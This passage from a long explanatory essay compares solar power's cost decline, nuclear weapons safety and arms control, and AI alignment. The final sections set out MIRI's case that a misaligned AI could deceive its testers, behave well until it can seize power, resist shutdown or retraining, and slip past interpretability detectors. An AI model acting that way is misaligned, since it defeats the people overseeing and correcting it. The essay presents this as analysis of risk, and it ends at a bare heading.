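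Sachs was much worse at picking techniques. His three examples were carbon capture, plug-in hybrid cars and solar-thermal plants, which use mirrors to boil water in deserts. He barely mentioned ordinary solar panels. Electric cars have done well, though most are not hybrids. Solar-thermal plants have a capacity of only about 7 gigawatts worldwide, and carbon capture still operates on a tiny scale.

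Michael Levi, an energy analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, warned in *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2013) that the new enthusiasm for innovation would disappoint people. Its supporters hoped to avoid the fights that had sunk carbon pricing in the US Congress. Levi argued that innovation policy also needs taxes or spending, requires officials to back particular firms, and still creates losers, because cutting emissions means burning less coal and oil. He also expected countries to fight over who got to make the new equipment, as the United States and the European Union did when they put duties on Chinese solar panels.

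Levi pointed out that the owner of an existing coal plant has already paid to build it, so to replace it, a new solar farm must cost less than the coal plant's fuel and upkeep alone. Cheap clean energy may therefore win most of the orders for new plants and still leave the old ones running. Levi thought that governments would also need regulation or a carbon price, and that the best use of innovation policy was to make these measures less expensive and so easier to pass.

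He also advised governments not to pay for widespread deployment of mature or nearly mature techniques, but the history of solar power is some evidence against that advice.

### Why solar panels became cheap

Bell Laboratories made the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and the early buyers wanted it for satellites. In his history *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), Gregory Nemet describes how American researchers developed the technique, Japan then built up a small market, Germany created a large one, and Chinese firms learned to manufacture for it at enormous scale.

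From 2000, a German law required grid operators to buy solar power for twenty years at a fixed price. This price started at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, many times the price of ordinary electricity, and customers covered the difference through their bills. Manufacturers anywhere in the world could now expect buyers for solar panels that would not have been worth buying without the guaranteed price.

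In *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (2018), Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to measure what made the cost of a solar module (a finished panel) fall by about 97 per cent between 1980 and 2012. They wrote an equation for the cost per watt using measurable quantities, such as the price of silicon, the amount of it in each cell, the size of the factory and the share of sunlight the cell turns into electricity.

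The difficulty is that all of these changed together. Suppose a square metre of panel falls in cost from $200 to $100, while its output rises from 100 watts to 150. The cost per watt falls from $2.00 to $0.67. If the cheaper manufacturing came first, it would get 75 per cent of the credit, and if it came second it would get only 50 per cent. Logarithms remove the effect of the order:

| Cause | Factor | Share of the fall |
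|---|---|---|
| Cheaper manufacturing | 2 | ln 2 / ln 3 = 63% |
| More watts per square metre | 1.5 | ln 1.5 / ln 3 = 37% |

The real equation has more terms but works on the same principle. Better efficiency was the largest single cause, at almost 25 per cent. Of the factors behind the engineering changes, public and private research mattered most over the whole period. After 2001, savings from larger factories became nearly as important, while workers' growing experience on the production line mattered much less.

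Some of that research, and nearly all the growth of the factories, happened because firms had a market to sell into. Trancik attributed about 60 per cent of the cost decline to policies that stimulated market growth. This estimate counts the improvements that came through a growing market as results of those policies, without comparing the real world with one that lacked them. Some buyers, such as owners of remote telephone masts, would have wanted panels anyway, but it is hard to see how such buyers could have bought enough in 2005 to keep a large factory busy.

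Solar modules sold for somewhat under a dollar a watt in 2012. By 2025 Chinese modules sold for about 10 cents a watt, though many of the firms making them were losing money at that price. IRENA estimated that electricity from new large solar plants cost 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 90 per cent less than in 2010. Lithium-ion battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and $108 in 2025, according to the research firm BloombergNEF.

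### How the forecasts turned out

Four of the wedges are easy to check. The recent figures come from the solar and wind trade bodies, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Energy Agency (IEA).

| Wedge | Needed by 2054 | Level in the 2004 paper | Recent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 2,000 GW | 3 GW | over 2,000 GW (2024) |
| Wind turbines | 2,000 GW | 40 GW | about 1,140 GW (2024) |
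| Nuclear power | 700 GW more | about 350 GW | about 380 GW (2024) |
| Carbon burial | 1 billion tons of carbon a year | about 0.01 billion | about 0.014 billion (2025) |

Solar capacity reached the target thirty years early, but that overstates solar's progress. Pacala and Socolow counted 3 gigawatts of panels as equal to 1 gigawatt of a coal plant that runs almost constantly. In practice, panels produce on average only about an eighth of their peak output. A full wedge has to replace about 5,500 terawatt-hours of coal power a year, and the research group Ember reports that solar generated about 2,130 in 2024, or 39 per cent of a wedge. A wedge should be 40 per cent full twenty years into its fifty-year ramp, so solar was almost exactly on schedule. Wind, at about 2,500 terawatt-hours, was slightly ahead.

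Two wedges on schedule are too few to hold emissions flat. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tons of fossil carbon dioxide for the year, or about 10.4 billion tons of carbon. Pacala and Socolow's plan called for 7 billion, and their projection without action reaches about 10.1 billion in 2026. Later data suggest that emissions in 2004 were closer to 7.8 billion, which would have grown to about 10.8 billion by now at 1.5 per cent a year. On this more generous comparison, the world is saving about 0.4 billion tons a year, roughly what a single wedge should be saving by now.

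Global fossil CO₂ emissions are projected to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, the first fall since the pandemic year of 2020. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent, so emissions may not fall at all. A fall may also not last, because it would be partly due to the war in Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and pushed up the price of oil. We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026) quotes Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the Global Carbon Budget, attributing about half the projected fall to the war and the wider Middle East crisis.

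The growth of solar power, wind power and electric vehicles prevented about 500 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions in 2026, according to We Demain. This offset two-thirds of the increase that rising energy demand would otherwise have caused. In an ordinary year, the remaining third would raise emissions. Researchers expect clean energy to offset between 64 and 79 per cent of such growth by 2028.

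Results vary widely by country. In 2026, emissions are set to fall by 0.9 per cent in China and 1.5 per cent in the European Union, and to rise by 4.4 per cent in India. Forty countries cut their fossil emissions significantly between 2016 and 2025 while their economies grew, compared with 22 in the decade before. Existing techniques can evidently support both growth and emissions cuts in many countries, which Sachs had written they could not do, though none of the forty has come close to zero emissions.

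Pacala and Socolow were right that existing techniques could grow enormously. The solar panels of the 2020s developed from the ones they listed and now cover more than 10,000 square kilometres. None of Hoffert's more exotic candidates, such as fusion or satellites, has supplied any commercial power. Several wedges failed for reasons that had little to do with invention. Ending deforestation needs no new device, but deforestation and other changes in land use still emit about 5 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports that these emissions are rising, partly because of peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia.

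But Hoffert was right that the energy sources of 2002 were not good enough. Solar power spread because it became about ten times cheaper after 2010, and research accounted for much of that drop. The argument for new technology is also still plausible for the last emission cuts. In 2021 the IEA estimated that almost half of the cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 would come from techniques that were not yet on the market. By 2023 it had lowered that share to about 35 per cent, mostly in sectors such as steel, cement, shipping and aviation.

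Existing batteries are cheap enough to store solar power until the evening, but affordable technology for storing it until winter is still missing. Jaccard (2020), in *Renewables Have Won*, argued that it was wrong to say renewable energy was already cheaper than fossil fuel, because solar and wind need costly storage. He also thought the claim harmful, since people might conclude that regulation and carbon prices were unnecessary. IRENA put the average cost of a large battery system in 2024 at $192 per kilowatt-hour of capacity. If the battery is charged daily and lasts for 4,000 uses, storing each kilowatt-hour costs about 5 cents, before interest and losses. A battery that stores summer power for the winter might be used only twenty times in its life, at nearly $10 per kilowatt-hour.

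Cheap solar panels have changed incentives more than any climate treaty has. A government that wants more electricity may now choose solar power for its own benefit, whatever other countries do, though this applies mainly to new power plants in sunny places. Hardin's problem remains where burning coal in an existing plant is still the cheapest choice. Coal emissions rose by a projected 0.6 per cent in 2026.

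### Solar power as a deliberate substitute

In 2025, users of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued about solar power. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, had posted notes suggesting that researchers develop safer substitutes for current AI designs. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone could make these substitutes competitive enough. A third participant agreed with Greenblatt and asked for a historical case in which people had deliberately steered towards a safer but less competitive technology.

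He offered solar power as the best candidate and then argued against it. He wrote that solar supplied only about 2 per cent of the world's energy, and that nobody had proved that subsidies, rather than ordinary technical progress, had made it competitive. Wind power, he wrote, would probably never be competitive without large subsidies. He thought plastic billiard balls were a more typical example. They may have spared some elephants, but they replaced ivory because they were far cheaper.

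Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, answered that solar and wind had already made a huge difference, and that renewables had reached about 40 per cent of energy production in the European Union. The sceptic replied that this figure was for electricity, and that he had meant all energy worldwide.

He was right about that. Renewables generated about 47 per cent of the EU's electricity in 2024 but met only about a quarter of its total energy use. His figure of 2 per cent was also reasonable. Solar supplied about 1.3 per cent of the world's energy in 2024 if a unit of electricity counts the same as a unit of heat from coal, and closer to 3 per cent if one counts the fuel a power station would have burned to produce that electricity.

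Solar's share of all energy is a poor guide to its future, though. Ember estimates that solar supplied 6.9 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and 8.8 per cent in the first half of 2025, and its output had been doubling about every three years. The claim about wind has held up badly. IRENA found that electricity from new onshore wind farms in 2024 cost an average of 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, the lowest of any source it covered, although this excludes the cost of backup for calm days.

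Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik had already supplied much of the evidence on subsidies that the sceptic asked for. Even with its limits, their estimate of 60 per cent makes it hard to defend his guess that policy had a small effect. A better objection is that people supported the policies for mixed reasons. The United States and Japan paid for solar research after the oil shocks of the 1970s largely to reduce oil imports, and many Germans who campaigned for the solar tariff wanted to replace nuclear power.

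Others in the discussion thought the question was too narrow, since government regulation routinely makes products safer and less competitive. One gave the example of explosives. Early chemists had only a few kinds and had to accept the unstable ones, but later chemists invented enough kinds to choose some that were both powerful and safe to handle.

Solar power probably most resembles the case of explosives. Governments paid for it for about two decades while it was worse than the alternatives, and most of the world adopted it only once it was better. This shows that a society can deliberately make a safer substitute competitive, but it is much weaker evidence that countries would keep using one that stayed more expensive. The method also doesn't work for every technology. Governments have supported nuclear power for seventy years without a similar fall in its cost, perhaps because a reactor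 is a huge building project, while a factory can make millions of identical solar panels and improve them every year.

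## Nuclear weapons: devices that work and a danger that remains

Unlike installing solar panels, adding to a nuclear arsenal makes a country's rivals less safe, and they usually respond by building more weapons of their own. In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964), Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York wrote that each side faced "steadily increasing military power and steadily decreasing national security", and that this dilemma had no technical solution. Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and York had run a weapons laboratory before becoming the Pentagon's chief scientist. Hardin borrowed the phrase "no technical solution" for *The Tragedy of the Commons*.

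### Why Wiesner and York gave up on defence

In the Battle of Britain, the defenders won by shooting down about a tenth of the attacking bombers on each raid. Each bomber delivered about ten loads before it was lost, which was not enough to break the country. By 1964 an attacker could have ten missiles for every important target, and most targets would not survive a single warhead. The defence now had to keep the average delivered below a tenth of a load per missile, compared with ten loads per bomber before, which made its job a hundred times harder.

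Wiesner and York concluded that stopping 90 per cent of the missiles would still be a complete defeat. That is a little too strong. If each of ten missiles has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through, the chance that at least one reaches the target is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

About a third of the targets would survive, but no government would call that a successful defence.

Defence also started late, because its designers had to learn what the attacker was building before they could plan against it. In the early 1950s the United States began SAGE, a continental network of radars and computers for shooting down bombers. By the time it was nearly ready, the Soviet Union had missiles that could destroy SAGE's few control centres and let the bombers through. The next system, Nike-Zeus, would have shot down warheads one by one over 50 to 70 cities. Missile designers responded with decoys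 and rockets that released several warheads, and the Pentagon abandoned Nike-Zeus. Wiesner and York thought research on defence was the best way to get engineers to invent countermeasures.

They were just as doubtful about shelters. Fallout shelters are useless if the attacker aims at cities, so a government that started with fallout shelters would end up building blast shelters and then moving people into those permanently. The other side might also take a large shelter programme as preparation for a first strike.

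They did think technology could protect the missiles themselves, by putting them in hardened silos or hiding them in submarines. A government that knows its missiles will survive an attack has less reason to fire early. Their claim was about deliberate war between great powers, and it applies much less well to accidents and the spread of weapons to new states.

### Accidents and unauthorised use

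A nuclear weapon has to work whenever the president orders it and never at any other time. Around 1960 the United States was much better at ensuring the first than the second. Members of Congress visiting allied bases in Europe found foreign pilots sitting in aircraft on the runway with working nuclear bombs on board, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

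The remedy was a lock called a permissive action link, which keeps a weapon from arming until somebody enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, officials wanted the locks in case an ally seized a weapon or a disturbed soldier tried to fire one, and Kennedy stopped sending weapons to allies until there were plans to install the locks. In June 1962 he ordered locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces (The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962)).

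The Joint Chiefs of Staff initially resisted the locks, arguing that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness. They accepted the locks partly because locked weapons could be spread more widely in a crisis while remaining under control. The defence secretary found in 1974 that many smaller weapons still had no locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the unlock code for land-based missiles in the United States was eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force says that nobody ever used such a code to enable a missile, which doesn't quite contradict him. American submarines went without such locks for decades, because a captain who had lost contact with headquarters might never receive the code. The navy relied instead on a procedure that required several crew members to act together.

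Locks do not protect against crashes and fires. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. According to some experts, only one switch prevented a full nuclear explosion. Later crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium.

By 1972, engineers at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, had designed a good safeguard against accidental detonation. They sealed the parts that fire the weapon behind a barrier with two openings, each closed by a switch called a strong link. One link opens only in response to a coded signal from the operator, and the other only in response to motion that matches the weapon's normal flight. If an accident has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past each link, and the links fail independently, it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting past both. The design also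 includes a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to explode but that fails in a fire before the strong links can.

This technique was available and fairly cheap. It entered the stockpile in 1977, but by 1990 only 52 per cent of American weapons had it, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by a panel of three physicists. The panel found "no technical reasons" for the delay. The Pentagon had given priority to new weapons and to maximising explosive power for a given weight, and official policy was to make weapons as safe as was "consistent with operational requirements". Several Sandia engineers, led by Bob Peurifoy, had spent some fifteen years pressing for older weapons to be upgraded or retired. One of their main worries was a missile carried by bombers on alert, because a fire during an engine-start drill might have set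 off its warhead or scattered its plutonium. The Pentagon took the missile off the bombers in 1990, after the press reported the danger.

Three-dimensional calculations of explosions, run on better computers, had meanwhile shown that some earlier two-dimensional results were misleading and that some warheads were riskier than anyone had thought. By 1995, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the armed services had dealt with most of the panel's concerns by retiring weapons and changing how crews handled them, rather than by redesigning warheads.

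### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The first proposal to stop the spread of nuclear weapons came when only the United States had them. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the American government, asked the United Nations to create an authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity worldwide, from uranium mines to reactors. His plan drew on a report by a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The group thought that inspectors could not reliably police national nuclear plants, because the same plant could serve a power or a bomb programme. If the authority alone could run such plants, the existence of a national plant would itself be a violation.

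Baruch added that violators should face certain punishment, and that no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed before any controls began. It would not give up its veto in a body where the United States could usually count on a majority, or let foreigners run its nuclear industry. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed the plan that December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks continued without result, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

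Better inspection equipment would probably not have saved the plan. It required each government to take a risk first, and neither trusted the other to follow. Stalin was already building a bomb, and the United States tested two more at Bikini Atoll within weeks of Baruch's speech. Without the demand about the veto, the plan would have offended Moscow less, but the Soviet Union would still have had to accept a permanent disadvantage in knowledge while the Americans kept their weapons.

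### The spread to new states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them, but those states promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

The treaty works largely because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Knowledge is a much smaller obstacle. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published information, and they produced a credible design in under three years. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency therefore concentrate on the material. They check a country's accounts of it, put seals and cameras where it is stored, and take samples. The agency treats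 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. This kind of accounting is why some people see nuclear inspection as a model for AI.

Inspectors can miss what a country doesn't declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The International Atomic Energy Agency then asked its members for wider access and began taking dust samples, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium long after the work has stopped. Sampling made inspections more effective, but only where governments let inspectors in.

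In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that ten might have them by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel (SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026)). Kennedy had said "unless we are successful", so his forecast was partly a warning about what would happen without an agreement.

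The dates fit the view that the treaty helped. Six states acquired nuclear weapons in the 25 years before it took effect in 1970, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has them. Only four more (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea) did so in the following 56 years, although the technology became easier to obtain. South Africa later dismantled its bombs. Three of the nine current nuclear states never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it.

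The treaty was one of several reasons few countries built nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop weapons work in the 1970s. Many other countries never wanted a bomb. Alliances are institutions too, so institutions still deserve most of the credit. No technique alone would have held the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine, because techniques for making bombs were improving.

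### What seismologists could hear

From 1945 to 1962, the total explosive power of atmospheric tests doubled about every three years and reached 511 megatons. Wiesner and York wrote that radioactive contamination from the tests was approaching a tenth of natural background radiation. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the air, the oceans and space. Each side could check the other's compliance from outside its territory, using aircraft that collected radioactive dust and, soon, satellites that could detect flashes.

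They left out underground tests partly because a small one looked much like an earthquake on a seismograph. American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union suspected that these visits were a cover for spying. In early 1963 it would accept two or three a year, and the Americans held out for seven.

In March 1963 witnesses told Congress that test detection had already advanced considerably since 1961, according to FAS Newsletter's *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963). Seismologists later found more dependable ways to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other and usually produce much stronger surface waves for the earthquake's size. Many earthquakes also start far deeper than anyone can drill.

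These methods widened what governments could agree on. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. American officials then accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because of a mistake about geology. They estimated the power of explosions from their tremors, using a conversion worked out in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The Soviet site in Kazakhstan sat on colder rock, so an explosion of the same size there looked larger from a distance.

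By the 1980s, verification had also become an excuse for avoiding a complete test ban. President Reagan said that problems with verification forced the United States to leave talks on a ban, while the geophysicists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden argued that on-site inspections were no longer necessary (Science for Peace). Governments finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, with a planned network of more than 300 monitoring stations. The network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, though the explosion's yield was below a kiloton. But the treaty has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. According to the former arms-control official Pierce Corden, the Bush administration did not ask the Senate to reconsider, while the Obama administration said it would and commissioned a new technical review, which came out in 2012. The Senate has not voted on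 the treaty again.

Better seismology removed an obstacle to a complete test ban, but it could not make governments want one. An American technical panel had already warned in 1961 that the test-ban question was not one "where positions should be controlled by the technical issues" (Fisk, in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*). Very small explosions are still hard to detect, and in 2026 American officials accused China of testing in secret.

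### Hotlines, treaties and deterrence

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exchanged messages that took hours to arrive. The following June their governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. The equipment was ordinary, but the two governments had not previously agreed to install it and staff both ends.

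Limits on the weapons themselves depended more on new techniques. Once satellites could photograph missile silos, each side could count the other's silos without sending inspectors. The first agreements therefore limited launchers. Both sides responded by putting several warheads on each missile, which satellite photographs could not reveal. Limiting warheads required governments to exchange data and let inspectors look inside the missiles.

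| Agreement | What it limited | Main means of checking | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Tests outside the ground | Air samples, satellites | In force |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Satellites | Ended in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Medium-range missiles on land | On-site inspection | Ended in 2019 |
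| START I, 1991 | Missiles, bombers and warheads | On-site inspection, data exchange | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Missiles, bombers and warheads | On-site inspection, data exchange | Expired in February 2026 |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty put Wiesner and York's argument into law. If a defence mainly leads the other side to build more missiles, both sides can save money and gain some safety by agreeing not to build one. Later attempts at defence did the harm they had predicted. In 1986 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating their nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over Reagan's plan for a new missile shield, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

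The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,187 at the start of 2026 (L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026)), a fall of about 83 per cent. Treaties made the cuts easier to check and harder to reverse, but the end of the Cold War gave both sides the reason to make them. In 1991 the American and Soviet leaders withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through matching promises, without a treaty or inspectors.

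The total is still falling because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads. But the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, to 9,745, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3,900 warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases, and that crews could launch some 2,100 of them at short notice. Even those 2,100 could destroy most of the large cities in the countries concerned, so cutting warheads by 83 per cent has not reduced the harm a war could do by the same proportion.

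New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, and China refused to take part (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026)). The Kremlin said at the time that both sides saw a need for quick talks. Six months later there was still no dialogue between them, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

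On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But they set no limits and agreed on no steps towards them, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, which may be a useful sign. The two largest arsenals are now without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years.

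### Institutions or luck?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some people, including Weinberg, credit deterrence, while others credit treaties and careful command. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, later said that luck had prevented nuclear war.

On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped small signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface near Cuba. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one man on board, the exhausted captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a staff officer who happened to be travelling with them, helped calm him down. Others doubt that the captain came so close to using it. The new locks were no protection in that crisis either. American missiles in Turkey did not have them yet, so the Joint Chiefs had to tell the local commander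 to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without Kennedy's permission.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and ground radar showed nothing. He reported a false alarm, and investigators later found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion. But US-Soviet relations were very tense, and they would have had only minutes to decide.

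These stories can support either side. The Soviet system had a person checking the computer's warning, and he did his job. But nobody had planned for Arkhipov to be on that submarine, and at Goldsboro one switch held when the bomb's other safety devices failed. Blair (2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, accepts Schlosser's finding that the risks were far greater than officials admitted, and that secrecy hid them even from presidents. If Schlosser is right, the officials who were sure their safeguards worked had poor evidence for it.

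The long peace is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was the same every year after 1949, when a second country got the bomb. The table gives the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 3% | 10% |

A yearly risk of nuclear war of 3 per cent or more now looks unlikely. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years, and he was wrong. But we cannot tell reliably from the record whether the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent. The lower figure would suggest that the safeguards are good, while the higher would mean that luck played a large part in avoiding war. Over the next 77 years, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to a 7 per cent chance of nuclear war, and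 a yearly risk of 1 per cent to about 54 per cent.

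## The case that AI needs a technical breakthrough

By 1972 Sandia's engineers had a good safeguard against accidental nuclear explosions, but the armed services were slow to install it. Many AI safety researchers think that superintelligence has no equivalent safeguard because nobody has found a technique for aligning it.

The best-known form of this argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act soon and forcefully.

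### Training shapes behaviour

Current AI models are neural networks, huge sets of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers choose a way to score outputs, and a program, rather than a person, adjusts the numbers little by little to improve the score. MIRI describes this as growing a system rather than designing it. Because the program can compare only outputs, it does not favour a network with the goals developers want over one that has different goals but would behave the same way throughout training.

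In 2022 Lauro Langosco and his colleagues showed this on a small scale. They trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end. It had learned to run to the end, which in training had earned the same score as getting the coin.

MIRI draws an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them appetites that only tended to go with having more descendants. A taste for sugar and fat, for example, served them well until people invented junk food. MIRI expects a superintelligence to end up with goals that are similarly imperfect substitutes for what its developers wanted, and to pursue them in ways nobody foresaw.

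Wrong goals would matter because capable systems finish long tasks by working around obstacles. The chess program Stockfish, for example, changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it but keeps playing to win. Being switched off or retrained is an obstacle to almost any goal, while money, computers and control over events help achieve it. MIRI therefore expects a superintelligence with nearly any wrong goal to try to take power from people.

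The evolutionary analogy has limits. MIRI concedes that training is much less random than natural selection, and developers can test a model and correct it as they go. Current models also learn first from vast amounts of human writing, so they have a fair grasp of what people value. MIRI replies that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes. The coin experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it would happen in a much larger model.

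### Why tests on weaker systems may mislead

MIRI compares testing an AI in a safe setting to judging a candidate for high office by how he uses power in a board game when he knows you are watching. A superintelligence with bad goals would have good reason to behave well until it could take over, so developers would see good behaviour whether a superintelligence's goals were good or bad.

A test is informative only if a dangerous system is likely to fail it. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a system is safe, and that a safe system passes a test 99 per cent of the time. If a dangerous system would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises the inspector's confidence to:

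0.99 / (0.99 + 0.10) ≈ 91%

If the dangerous system is clever enough to pass 95 per cent of the time, the same result raises it only to:

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

Developers can also try to look inside the network. MIRI doubts that this would be enough, because the planning ability that would make a superintelligence dangerous would also make it useful. Yudkowsky adds that training a model until a detector stops finding bad thoughts will partly reduce those thoughts and partly produce ones that the detector misses.

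Other problems may not arise until a system is capable enough to have real options for taking over. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could create some of these problems early in a laboratory and practise solving them. That would help only with the problems they had foreseen, and only if the solutions still worked on a far stronger system.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having no second attempt. Developers can fail repeatedly with weaker systems, but the first system able to overpower humanity has to be safe the first time anyone runs it. If researchers had unlimited retries, he would expect them to work out what to do within a hundred years. He thinks they currently lack the necessary technique. He has written that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, because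 the ideas that work will turn out to be simple.

He would accept an AI capable of some decisive feat of engineering if it had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

This part of the argument depends on how suddenly dangerous abilities arrive. If systems improve gradually, some of them may try to evade control and fail, and people would learn from the damage. MIRI expects such warnings to do little good, because the first systems to deceive their testers will be bad at it and observers may conclude that the behaviour is harmless.

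If MIRI is right, nobody could comply with a law that required superintelligence to be safe. The Alkali Act could rely on an existing invention, Gossage's tower. The French minister's deadline forced a new invention at Marseille, but experts could see that Rougier's trenches worked. MIRI doubts that anyone could reliably recognise a solution to alignment. It thinks even a well-funded crash programme would fail, because too few people can tell a sound proposal from a lethal one. It calls this an organisational problem as well as a technical one. It therefore wants a worldwide halt, which would itself require a very demanding institution.

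### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, agreed with an important part of this argument when it announced that it had no way to steer a potentially superintelligent AI or prevent it from going rogue. It wrote, "We need new scientific and technical breakthroughs." Its main method for steering models at the time was to have people rate a model's answers and train the model to give answers they would rate highly. This method stops working once the raters can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one.

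OpenAI gave its new Superalignment team four years to solve the problem and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then have it do much of the remaining work.

The company disbanded the team ten months later. According to MIRI, this followed mass resignations, and Jan Leike, who had led the team, said that OpenAI was cutting corners on safety and giving his researchers too few resources. The programme ended too early to show whether its research plan would have worked, so we can learn little from it about how hard alignment is. People who think that AI mainly needs better institutions can fairly cite it as evidence.

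### More researchers, some of them automated

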